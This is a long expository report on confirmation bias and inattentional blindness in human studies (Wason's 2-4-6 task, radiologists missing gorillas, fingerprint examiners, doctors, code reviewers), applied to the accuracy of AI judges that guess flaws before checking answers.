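Suppose a judge assigns a 20% probability to a date being wrong, which is odds of 1 to 4. It then finds evidence that would turn up 90% of the time if the date were wrong and 80% of the time if it were right. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the probability rises only to about 22%. It would take twelve independent pieces of evidence like this to reach 50%, and web pages that copy one another are not independent. A judge that considers only the 90% will treat the error as nearly proven.

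A better check can change the belief a lot in either direction. Suppose a reference work is right 95% of the time and gives the rival date when it is wrong. Looking up the date then raises the belief from 20% to 83% or lowers it to about 1%. Evidence can also be strong even if it rarely appears. Something that appears in only 10% of cases with the flaw but 1% of cases without it has a likelihood ratio of 10.

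In experiments that Klayman and Ha discuss, people chose questions to find out whether a stranger was an extrovert. Many chose "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Asking about extrovert behaviour was reasonable, but introverts and extroverts answer this question in much the same way, so the answers could not be used to tell them apart. Asking a language model to list the problems in a paragraph may have the same defect if the model would list some for any paragraph.

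Psychologists call a related habit pseudodiagnosticity. *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012) describes it as preferring to gather several pieces of information about one hypothesis rather than find out what a single piece implies for both. In the usual task, a patient with a cough and leg pain has either disease A or disease B. Participants learn that, say, 65% of people with A have a cough, and they may ask for one more figure. Michael Doherty and colleagues argued in 1979 that only the frequency of a cough in B was useful, because it completes a likelihood ratio. Most participants instead asked how common leg pain is in A.

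Crupi and colleagues argue that this choice is often the best one. Someone who knows nothing about the missing figures should treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which averages 50%. A cough is then more likely with A (65%) than with B (50%), so the probability of A is 57%. Learning the frequency of leg pain in A raises the expected chance of a correct diagnosis by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the frequency of a cough in B, mainly because a very low figure for leg pain would make B much more likely than A. When the frequency of a cough in A is 35%, it is better to ask about a cough in B, and most participants did.

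The task therefore doesn't prove that people search badly, though Crupi and colleagues don't claim it proves that people search well. Their defence also applies only when the missing figures are unknown. It doesn't excuse the first Apollo judge for ignoring the alternative, because that judge could have inferred from the moonwalk that "21 July 1969" appears on many pages.

### Counting an impression twice

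Strong evidence can also mislead if the evaluator counts it more than once. Suppose its first reading of a sentence gives an impression with a likelihood ratio of 4, which properly raises a 20% belief to 50%. The evaluator writes down its suspicion, rereads the sentence, has the same impression and counts it again. The belief rises to 80% without any new evidence.

A model that reads an answer, notes its suspicions and then rereads both is at risk of this error, especially if its prompt calls the suspicions "findings", as the branch-and-rethink prompt does. Rereading is worthwhile if the model finds something it missed the first time. The suspicions add no evidence beyond the text that prompted them.

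Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, discuss a subtler version of the error. It can be reasonable to judge new evidence in light of what one already believes. A judge with good grounds for thinking a date wrong may doubt a web page that supports the date, but it is a mistake to treat that doubt as a further reason to think the date wrong. Rabin and Schrag quote a story by the philosopher Karl Popper, who described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. Adler explained it by his own theory without having seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the experience was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold, and suspected that the earlier cases had been no sounder than this one.

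### Misreading contrary evidence

Rabin and Schrag also built a model of someone who weighs evidence correctly but sometimes misreads it. One of two hypotheses is true, and the person starts undecided. They then receive a series of independent signals, each of which points to the true hypothesis with probability θ. Once the person leans one way, they misread each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability q, without noticing.

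Suppose θ is 0.75 and q is 0.5, and the person leans the wrong way. A quarter of the signals support the mistake anyway. The person also misreads half of the other three-quarters, so 62.5% of all signals seem to support it. Since this is more than half, further evidence tends to strengthen the false belief. In general this happens when

q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

which for these signals means misreading more than a third of the contrary ones. At q = 0.5, about 13% of such people end up certain of the wrong hypothesis, however much evidence they receive. If the signals point to the truth only 60% of the time, 34% do.

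A hypothesis-first evaluator is worse off if it starts with a false guess than if it starts undecided. In Rabin and Schrag's model, with the first set of values, someone who starts out 75% confident in the wrong hypothesis has a 48% chance of never giving it up. The chance is higher when the evidence is weak. Someone who is 60% confident of a falsehood, receives signals that are right 55% of the time and misreads a third of those that contradict the belief has nearly an 80% chance of keeping it forever.

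In this model, the favoured hypothesis is still right more often than wrong on average, but the person is too sure of it. An AI judge sees a few passages, not an endless series of signals, and nobody knows its value of q. Even so, more checking need not correct a bad guess. This could explain why branch-and-rethink's accuracy fell when Jiao and colleagues added a third and fourth turn, but they did not measure how the AI model read contrary evidence.

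### How good the guesses have to be

A simple model covers the other error, missing unanticipated flaws. Suppose an answer has one flaw. The evaluator's coverage is c, it catches a guessed flaw with probability s_in, and it catches an unguessed one with probability s_out. Its chance of catching the flaw is

detection = c × s_in + (1 − c) × s_out

Let s_0 be the chance that the same evaluator would catch the flaw by reading without guesses. If guessing helps with the flaws it covers and hurts with the rest, guessing first is better only when

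c > (s_0 − s_out) / (s_in − s_out)

Suppose s_in is 0.9, s_out is 0.2 and s_0 is 0.6. The coverage threshold is then 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. With 50% coverage, the evaluator catches 55% of flaws, fewer than the 60% it would catch by reading without guesses. With 80% coverage, it catches 76%. If it also reads the rest of the answer with some care, so that s_out rises to 0.4, the threshold falls to 40%.

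An evaluator can have high average coverage and still miss most rare flaws. Suppose 80% of flaws are of common kinds, which the evaluator guesses 90% of the time, and the rest are of rare kinds, which it guesses 10% of the time. Overall coverage is 74% and detection is about 72%, compared with 60% from reading without guesses. But the evaluator catches only 27% of the rare flaws. Training against it could make those flaws more common, since the trained model would receive little penalty for them, and coverage would then fall.

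A longer list of guesses also brings more false alarms. If the evaluator wrongly confirms each false guess 10% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, three guesses condemn a sound answer 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). The table combines this with invented coverage figures and the same values of s_in and s_out:

| Guesses | Coverage | Flaws caught | Sound answers condemned |
|---|---|---|---|
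| 1 | 40% | 48% | 10% |
| 3 | 65% | 66% | 27% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% | 65% |

A single model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If a model checks for three guessed flaws, and each check wrongly finds a flaw in 10% of sound answers, the model rejects 10% of sound answers when all three checks are wrong about the same answers, and 30% when no two are wrong about the same answer.

Positive tests are efficient when flaws are rare, but false alarms also do more damage. Suppose only 20 answers in 100 have a flaw and the evaluator makes three guesses about each answer. It catches about 13 of the flaws and wrongly faults about 22 of the 80 sound answers, so most of the answers it faults are sound.

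### What an experiment would have to measure

The coverage model needs five quantities: coverage, the two detection rates with guesses, the detection rate without them, and the rate at which the evaluator confirms false guesses. An experimenter could insert known flaws into sound answers, record the evaluator's guesses before it checks them, and then run the same evaluator on the same answers without the guessing step. Testing the evaluator on unaltered sound answers would show how often it confirms false guesses, and collecting several guesses per answer would show how much those mistakes overlap.

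Starting from known flaws also takes far fewer checks than searching for missed ones. In the earlier example with 100 claims, 4 of the 10 wrong claims lay outside the guess, so examining a known error reveals a gap in the guess 40% of the time, while checking a random claim outside the guess does so only about 4% of the time. Klayman and Ha show that this advantage holds whenever errors are rarer than the claims the guess leaves out.

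False confirmations alone do not prove that an evaluator over-confirms. The experimenter would also have to record how often the same evidence appears with and without the flaw, and check whether the evaluator's belief changed more than this likelihood ratio warrants.

Comparing s_in with s_out is not enough to show that guessing helps, because evaluators probably guess the obvious flaws. If an evaluator catches 90% of the flaws it guesses and would have caught 90% of them without guessing, then guessing did not improve detection. The experimenter therefore has to run the evaluator without guesses too, and measure separately how often it catches the flaws it guessed in the other run and the flaws it did not.

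## Laboratory experiments on people testing a guess

A person who tests a guess can choose uninformative checks, misread the results, or miss something the guess left out. Psychologists have mostly studied these failures separately.

### Checks that a wrong guess will pass

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason told them each time whether the set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

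Most students first thought of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Every set that fits that idea also fits the real rule, so Wason kept answering yes. One 19-year-old tried four positive tests (8, 10, 12; 14, 16, 18; 20, 22, 24; and 1, 3, 5), then announced that the rule was to add two each time. A negative test such as 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because her rule excluded it but Wason would have said yes.

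Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Twenty-two announced a wrong one, and one never announced any. For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of sets that were incompatible with a reason the student had written down to sets that were compatible. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 who announced a wrong rule, 15 of whom never tried an incompatible set. The successful students also tested more sets before announcing a rule, averaging eight, while the others averaged fewer than four.

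Eighteen of the 22 announced a rule that included the reason they had given for their first set. In effect, they had written down a guess before testing it, as a hypothesis-first evaluator does, and then kept it.

Many students corrected themselves once Wason told them they were wrong. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right at the next attempt. Others only reworded the same rule. The 19-year-old next announced that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that the two differences were equal, and then that one adds the same number each time. She finally tried 1, 4, 9 and found the answer. An AI judge normally has nobody to correct it during a review.

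The low success rate has held up well over decades of repetition, but the task puts positive tests at a disadvantage. The numbers 2, 4, 6 lead people to guesses that are too narrow, and Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests can't refute a wrong guess of that kind. Wason's students could also keep inventing confirming sets forever, whereas an evaluator has a finite answer to check. If it checks enough sentences, it will eventually reach one that its guess doesn't cover.

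*Confirmation Bias in a Simulated Research Environment* (Mynatt, Doherty and Tweney, 1977) used a more realistic task, a computer simulation in which participants had to work out the laws behind the events they saw. After forming a hypothesis, participants tended to choose settings that would probably confirm it over settings where they could test an alternative. But when they saw evidence that plainly contradicted a wrong hypothesis, they generally rejected the hypothesis. Their bias was mostly in which settings they chose, so if evaluators are similar, making them run better checks would help more than urging them to be open-minded about the results.

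### Questions that assume the answer

In *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, Snyder and Swann (1978) asked 58 women to choose 12 questions from a list of 26 for interviewing a stranger. Some were asked to find out whether the stranger was an extrovert, and others whether the stranger was an introvert. Each group chose more of the questions suited to the type it was testing for. The questions suited to extroverts included one about livening up a party.

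In a further experiment, Snyder and Swann told some participants that only 7 of the 30 women in the stranger's sorority were extroverts, and told others that 23 were. The first group thought the stranger less likely to be an extrovert but chose much the same questions. Offering $25 for the most informative set of questions also made no detectable difference.

The questions also affected the answers people gave. Snyder and Swann had 40 pairs of students carry out the interviews, and 12 judges listened to recordings of the answers without hearing the questions. They rated the people whose interviewers had tested for extroversion as more extroverted, confident, poised and energetic than those whose interviewers had tested for introversion. An evaluator's questions can't change a finished answer in this way, but they can change the search results it gets, as happened when the Apollo judge searched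 for the rival date.

The list of questions explains much of the result. Snyder and Swann had asked nine students which questions people would typically ask someone they already knew to be an extrovert or an introvert, and 21 of the 26 questions fell into one of these two groups. The other five included questions about charities and career goals. Participants therefore had few questions to choose from that would help them tell the two types apart.

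Trope and Bassok (1982) and Skov and Sherman (1986) therefore offered people better questions. Skov and Sherman, for example, had people identify imaginary creatures and told them how common each feature was in two species. In both studies, people mainly chose questions whose answers would separate the two possibilities, though Skov and Sherman also found a weaker preference for asking about features that the hypothesis made likely. So people can recognize a good test when offered one. But the experimenters had supplied the figures for both species, and an AI judge rarely has such figures. McKenzie, a psychologist, lists supplying them among the interventions that get people to consider an alternative at all.

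Even a good question can lead to over-confirmation if the tester misjudges how strongly each answer counts as evidence. Suppose that 90% of one species and 50% of another have a certain feature, and that a creature is equally likely to belong to either. A yes raises the probability of the first species from 50% to 64%, while a no lowers it to 17%, so the no is much stronger evidence. *Information Selection and Use in Hypothesis Testing* (Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues, 1992) reports that people treat the two answers as closer in strength than they are. Since 70% of creatures in this example would get a yes, someone who makes this mistake will usually end up too sure of the first species.

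### Reading evidence with a view already formed

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper asked 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it to read about the same two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deterred murder and one finding the opposite. One study compared murder rates before and after states adopted the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped which method supported which conclusion, so the quality of the method couldn't explain the students' preferences. Both groups judged the study that agreed with them to be more convincing and better conducted, and both reported that their views had become stronger.

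The first of these findings is more secure than the second. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one on the death penalty, and found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly. People can evidently judge unwelcome evidence harshly and still be moved by it a little.

The students had held their opinions for some time and presumably cared about them, so this is what Nickerson calls the motivated form of the bias. A judge that began to suspect a date a moment ago is in a different position. The task in *Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) was much closer to an evaluator's. Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their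 own theoretical perspective. Like a reward model, they had to give a verdict on a fixed text, but the same caution applies because they also had a theory to defend.

An experiment that Rabin and Schrag cite in support of their model involved no such commitment. In *Interference in Visual Recognition*, Bruner and Potter (1964) showed people blurred photographs that slowly came into focus but never became sharp. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture recognized it, compared with more than half of those who started with a slightly blurred one, even though both groups finished at the same degree of blur. Bruner and Potter thought this was partly because people found it hard to give up wrong guesses formed from poor cues.

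This is some of the best evidence from people that the order matters, because the late starters had less opportunity to guess early. It suggests an evaluator should avoid guessing from a glance. Branch-and-rethink reads both responses in full before noting any issues, so its guesses should start from better cues than a blur and may do less harm.

### Why explaining a guess makes it seem truer

An evaluator that guesses a flaw first also writes its guess down, sometimes with a reason, before it checks. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Koehler, 1991) reviews experiments in which people similarly had to explain why a possibility might be true, or imagine that it was. Afterwards they expressed more confidence that it was true.

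Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe a typical case, an experiment that Carroll published in 1978. Some participants imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election and others imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Those who imagined a Ford victory then judged it more likely than the others did. Being told to imagine a candidate winning is not evidence that he will win, so the difference between the groups was an error, whichever candidate was ahead.

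Hirt and Markman (1995) note that naming a particular future event is enough to make people see it as more likely, and Koriat and colleagues add that the effect is particularly strong when people have to imagine or explain the event first. If AI judges behave the same way, a prompt that asks only for a list of suspicions should do less harm than one that asks the judge to argue for each suspicion before looking anything up. The two prompts would be easy to compare.

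Koehler argues that people carry out the task by temporarily assuming that the hypothesis is true and then asking how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they represent the problem, evaluate evidence and look for information in ways that favor the hypothesis over the alternatives. All three changes would fit the Apollo judge, which stopped considering the splashdown, took uninformative pages as proof and never looked up the time of the landing.

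On Koehler's account, any task that makes someone treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, and explaining or imagining the hypothesis are only two examples. Another would be the common instruction to AI judges to assume that an answer contains a mistake and find it. The instruction is meant to make the judge more thorough, but if Koehler is right, it also makes the judge more likely to believe in whatever mistake it comes up with.

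The basic effect has held up. Tešić and Hahn, writing about explanations much later, say that research has consistently found that explaining an event or phenomenon increases confidence in it. It is harder to say how much this would matter for an evaluator. These experiments measured confidence, and an evaluator that has to accept or reject a flaw will change its verdict only if the extra confidence takes it past its threshold for accepting. If that threshold is 50%, a rise from 20% to 30% would change nothing, while a rise from 45% to 55% would produce a false alarm whenever the flaw wasn't real. Carroll's participants also couldn't look up the winner of an election that hadn't happened. A judge with a reference work can look up the landing date, and a clear result might eliminate the effect.

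People also seem to be less confident in hypotheses they produce themselves than in ones they are given. In a 1994 experiment, Koehler asked some participants to name, for instance, the film they thought most likely to win the Oscar for Best Picture, and gave others a film that someone else had named. Those who had come up with the film themselves gave it a lower probability, which suggests that people don't cling to a guess because it is theirs. McKenzie includes this experiment among those in which people considered alternatives, probably because anyone searching for a winner thinks of several other films.

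This is not very reassuring, because films compete for one Oscar, so thinking of a second film is a reason to doubt the first, whereas an answer can have several flaws at once. An evaluator can think of a wrong landing date, then a wrong splashdown date and then a misplaced astronaut without considering that the landing date might be correct. It needs to consider that possibility, and listing more flaws won't necessarily lead it to do so. Experimenters have directly tested whether instructions to consider the opposite can help.

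If language models behave like Koehler's participants, experiments that give an AI judge a suspicion will overestimate how confident a judge is in suspicions it forms itself.

### The gorilla and the missing plot

*Gorillas in Our Midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999) reports the most famous demonstration that people miss what they aren't looking for. Viewers watched a film of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit walked into the middle of the scene. About half the viewers didn't notice, though hardly anyone misses the gorilla when watching without counting.

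Other researchers have found this kind of blindness many times. Simons and Chabris also found that viewers noticed an unexpected figure more often when it resembled what they were watching and when the counting was easier. By analogy, an evaluator checking the landing date might notice a wrong splashdown date but miss a faulty argument. The analogy is loose, because viewers can see the gorilla only while it is on screen, whereas an evaluator can reread a finished answer many times. The viewers were also counting passes, not testing a guess about what is true.

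Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, came closer by giving students a dataset and giving some of them hypotheses to consider. The dataset, which Yanai and Lercher had invented, supposedly recorded the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took on one day. They chose the numbers so that a plot of steps against body mass index showed a gorilla waving. One group had to consider three hypotheses: that men and women took different numbers of steps on average, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

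Students without hypotheses found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (p = 0.034). Yanai and Lercher describe them as almost five times more likely to find it, which overstates the effect by treating a ratio of odds as a ratio of probabilities. If 25% of the students with hypotheses had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others did, which is about two and a half times the share. The comparison included only 33 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

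The students with hypotheses missed the gorilla mostly because they didn't plot the data. They could test all three hypotheses by calculating averages and correlations, and many stopped there. Similarly, the Apollo judge looks up the landing but not the splashdown. A judge that doesn't know the right date can't tell that 26 July is wrong, however carefully it reads the text. It has to look the date up, and its guess gives it no reason to do that.

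Inviting those students to report anything else was evidently not enough to make them explore the data as often as the other group did. Many evaluation prompts end with a similar request to mention any other problems after the listed checks. Yanai and Lercher's result is a reason to doubt that such a request makes up for the narrower search, but a weak one because the sample was small.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argue in a critique, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, that nobody looks at data without some expectation of what might be interesting, so the second group had hypotheses too, if only vague ones. They also object that the gorilla had nothing to do with health, and compare the students who missed it to a meteorologist who fails to notice a gorilla-shaped cloud. They say the experimenters distracted people and then revealed what they had missed, as a magician does. Someone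 told to look for something unusual would presumably have found it.

Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that the gorilla only showed whether students had plotted the data, which any analyst should do early because a plot also reveals clusters and outliers. They said they had intended to measure distraction. They accepted that everyone brings background knowledge to a dataset, but they reserved the word "hypothesis" for an idea that someone sets out to test.

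This answers the complaint about the cloud fairly well. An unanticipated flaw in an answer is also more relevant to an evaluator than a gorilla, since the evaluator's job is to find flaws. But the critics' point about instructions is useful. In a second reply, *Data bias*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) write that the alternative to a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis. An evaluator following that advice would try to improve its coverage. Yanai and Lercher would advise it to spend part of its time reading with no particular flaw in mind. An evaluator could do both, and which one catches more flaws depends on how good its guesses can get.

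Neither side discusses what seems to be the design's biggest weakness, which is that the students with hypotheses had three extra problems to solve. They may have skipped the plot because they were busy or tired, or because they felt they had done enough. Yanai and Lercher found that these students were more likely to abandon the exercise early or never start it, with an odds ratio of 2.15 among 44 students, though a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.21). They suggest that having a hypothesis may lead people to give up on their data too soon, but the longer assignment could equally explain the difference. A third group, given three equally demanding calculations without hypotheses, would have helped to separate the effect of the guess from the effect of the extra work.

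## Studies of professionals who search with something in mind

The students in these experiments were new to their tasks. Radiologists, fingerprint examiners, doctors and programmers look for faults for a living, so practice might keep them from accepting false guesses or missing faults they didn't guess.

Case reports give some reason to doubt this. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes several oversights. A 15-centimetre piece of catheter stayed in one patient for 12 years, although doctors had several chances to spot it on X-rays and CT scans. In another report, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who were trying to rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object. Experts evidently miss things that look obvious afterwards. But such cases come to light only because somebody made a mistake, and it would take an experiment to find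 out what the same doctors would have seen with nothing particular in mind.

### Radiologists looking for one thing

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths, in five sets of CT images. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the radiologists didn't report it. An eye tracker showed that more than half of those who missed it had looked straight at it. None of 25 people without medical training noticed it, so the radiologists' expertise gave them little protection, if any.

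Radiologists who miss a gorilla in a scan may just be good at ignoring what doesn't matter, so *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they also miss medically important findings. Fifty radiologists looked for lung nodules in chest scans, the last of which also showed a 9.1-centimetre breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds failed to report the mass and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss them.

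In a follow-up, 30 other radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities. Only 3% missed the mass and 10% missed the lymph nodes, according to a summary in Physician's Weekly. As Hults and colleagues point out, this group had a list of possible findings that included both abnormalities, so the mass was evidently easy to see for a radiologist who had it in mind. These radiologists resembled an evaluator whose guesses cover more of the possible flaws. The follow-up therefore doesn't show how much a radiologist would find without a list.

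Hults and colleagues also describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found lesions in an average of 55.5 patients. Knowing what to look for clearly helped, but every patient had a lesion, so the comparison can't show how often the same instructions would lead a radiologist to report one in a healthy patient.

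The evidence on expertise is mixed outside radiology too. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Only about 5% of 699 anaesthetists and trainees noticed a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray, and experience made little difference. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Experience may help people notice the unexpected when their work has taught them to watch for it, as police watch for guns, but the missed breast mass shows that it doesn't always help.

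### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists are also more likely to miss an abnormality if they have already found another one in the same image. They call this satisfaction of search, after an early theory that they stop looking because the first find satisfies them. The effect accounts for up to a third of some kinds of reading error, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*.

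The review covers two other explanations. People may keep looking, but mostly for things that resemble what they have found, or the first find may occupy attention and memory that they need to find the second. Each explanation has some experimental support, and none accounts for all the results.

Eye tracking shows that people looked at many of the targets they missed. In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. People searching for letters in simpler laboratory displays had looked at only about half of the targets they missed. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues suggest that abnormalities are harder to tell from their surroundings than letters are, so a glance is less likely to be enough. A wrong date in a plausible sentence is also hard to tell from its surroundings.

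Early experiments overestimated the effect. They compared how often people found a target when it was the only one with how often they found it after finding another, but the target people find second is usually the harder one to spot. A reanalysis of one dataset that corrected for this reduced the estimated effect by about two-fifths.

The newest estimate comes from Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*. They hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and asked people to find them all. Some photographs contained one faint face, and others contained the same face in the same place plus a more obvious one elsewhere. Eighteen radiologists found the faint face 68.5% of the time when it was alone and 50.0% of the time when the obvious face was there. For 60 people without medical training, the figures were 58.3% and 48.1%.

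People who had found the obvious face missed the faint one partly because they stopped searching too soon. When untrained participants missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found the obvious face, compared with 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who tended to keep looking after finding one face also lost less accuracy on the second. The radiologists stopped early too. Hollingworth and colleagues set a pace of 30 seconds per image, which may have encouraged early stopping. The sample of radiologists was also small, and they searched for faces instead of lesions.

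In *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers*, Adamo, Roque and colleagues (2023) showed simulated breast images to 34 people experienced in breast imaging and 42 students. Participants found 52.2% of lesions that were alone in an image but 29.6% of the same lesions when they had already found another, and the drop was the same size in both groups. After finding one lesion, students found 36.7% of second lesions of the same kind and 18.9% of those of a different kind, whereas the experienced group found about 30% of either.

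Experience may therefore stop a first find from steering the search towards similar things without preventing the overall loss. But the experienced group found no more lesions than the students, which suggests that searching the simulated images drew little on their training.

A hypothesis-first evaluator may also miss further errors once it has confirmed a guess. If it only has to decide whether an answer contains an error, it has no reason to continue after confirming one. Hollingworth and colleagues note that the problem is especially serious when the first find is a false alarm and the second, missed one is a cancer. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flags the landing date might stop before it checks the splashdown. Over-confirmation could therefore cause missed flaws, although these experiments tested only the effect of finding a real target first.

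### Fingerprints and the rest of the case

Most radiology experiments count missed abnormalities. Forensic studies are more informative about over-confirmation, because fingerprint examiners often know whom the police suspect before they compare the prints.

In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings. The US Justice Department's Inspector General later concluded that the examiners had begun with a real and unusual resemblance between the two prints, then used Mayfield's print as a guide and started to see details in the blurred Madrid print that weren't there. A single case can't show how common this kind of error is, or whether the examiners would have made the same mistake without using Mayfield's print as a guide.

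In *Why Experts Make Errors*, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave each of six fingerprint experts eight pairs of prints that the expert had judged years earlier, presented as if they were new. Half of the pairs came with a statement that pointed away from the earlier decision, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. The experts changed their decisions on 4 of the 24 pairs with a statement and 2 of the 24 without one.

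The prints were the same, so each changed decision was an inconsistency, and four of the six experts changed at least one. But the evidence that the statements had an effect is a difference of two decisions, which could easily be chance. The experiment is better evidence that experts sometimes contradict their own earlier decisions than that a suspicion changes what they see.

Later studies strengthen the second claim. Cooper and Meterko (2019), in *Cognitive Bias Research in Forensic Science*, reviewed 29 studies from 14 forensic fields. Information about the suspect or the crime influenced the conclusions of practitioners or trainees in 9 of the 11 studies that examined it. Knowing an earlier decision influenced their conclusions in all four studies that tested it. These counts don't show how large the effects were, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.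 Still, the results make it hard to argue that training removes the problem.

A confession is real evidence of guilt, but the jury will hear about it separately from the fingerprint match. If the confession also influenced the examiner's match, the jury counts it twice, much as the evaluator does when it treats its first impression as new evidence. Avoiding this double counting is one reason for sequential unmasking, in which examiners analyse the mark from the crime scene before they see the suspect's print.

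### Doctors with a leading diagnosis

Forensic examiners usually get their suspicions from someone else. Doctors form their own, often within the first minute of a consultation, so they are more like an evaluator that makes its own guesses.

Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2012), in *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments*, described patients to family doctors one piece of information at a time. Each patient might have either of two diseases, and the first details favoured one of them. The doctors then rated how strongly each further symptom supported either disease. Compared with doctors who rated the same symptoms outside the patient's story, these doctors tended to see the symptoms as supporting whichever disease they already thought more likely. This is much like the misreading in Rabin and Schrag's model, and it made the doctors more confident when the evidence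 should have left their opinions unchanged.

However, some of the same researchers found that suggesting diagnoses to doctors early helps. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 family doctors diagnosed simulated patients on a computer. Doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses right after reading the patient's initial complaint were correct about six percentage points more often than doctors who saw no list. Those who saw the list only after gathering information were not clearly more accurate than doctors who saw no list.

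Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, then built such lists into the software that doctors use for patient records. Thirty-four doctors used their usual software while seeing six actors playing patients, and the new version while seeing six others on a different day. Accuracy was about 50% with the usual software and 58% with the new version, but because the day and patients also changed, it is a little less certain that the lists caused the whole gain.

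Both findings can be true because distortion and suggestion affect different steps. Distortion begins when a doctor has a favourite diagnosis, and it affects how the doctor weighs evidence. An early list affects which diseases the doctor considers, so it raises what this report calls coverage. As an invented example, suppose doctors think of the right disease for 70 of 100 patients and wrongly reject it for a tenth of those, partly through distortion. They get 63 diagnoses right. If a list helps them think of the right disease for 77 patients and they still wrongly reject it for a tenth of those, they get about 69 right. Accuracy would rise by about six points without any improvement in how the doctors read evidence.

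The timing of the list probably matters for the same reason. A doctor who sees the list only after questioning the patient has already chosen questions based on their own ideas, and the answers may be of little use for judging a disease that the list newly suggests. The early list also contained several diseases, and each was a reason to doubt the others because it offered another possible diagnosis.

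An evaluator might gain less from early suggestions than a doctor does, because flaws in an answer don't compete with each other the way possible diagnoses do. False alarms are also a bigger risk for an evaluator, since many of the answers it sees are sound, while a patient who goes to the doctor usually has something wrong. The diagnostic trials are good evidence that early suggestions can improve coverage, but they measured how accurately doctors chose a diagnosis, not how often they wrongly called a healthy person ill.

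### Programmers reviewing code

Code review is the closest human parallel to an AI judge's work. Before a team adds a change to its software, another programmer reads the change and comments on any mistakes. Reviewers can often see colleagues' earlier comments, which might draw their attention to one kind of bug and away from others.

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) tested this with 85 developers in *Primers or Reminders?*. Each developer reviewed one of two short programs, and each program contained two bugs of one kind and one of another. Some reviewers saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. Spadini and colleagues counted how many reviewers found the second bug of that kind, and how many found the bug of the other kind.

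| Bug still to find | Reviewers who saw the comment | Reviewers who saw no comment |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1, same kind as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Program 1, different kind | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Program 2, same kind as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Program 2, different kind | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

In the first program, the gain on the named kind of bug was large. The comment warned that the program would crash if given an empty value, which reviewers rarely check for because they expect whoever calls the code to prevent it. In the second program, the comment was about a wrong result in an unusual case, which reviewers look for anyway, and the gain was small enough to be chance. A suspicion seems to help most when it is about something the reviewer wouldn't have considered.

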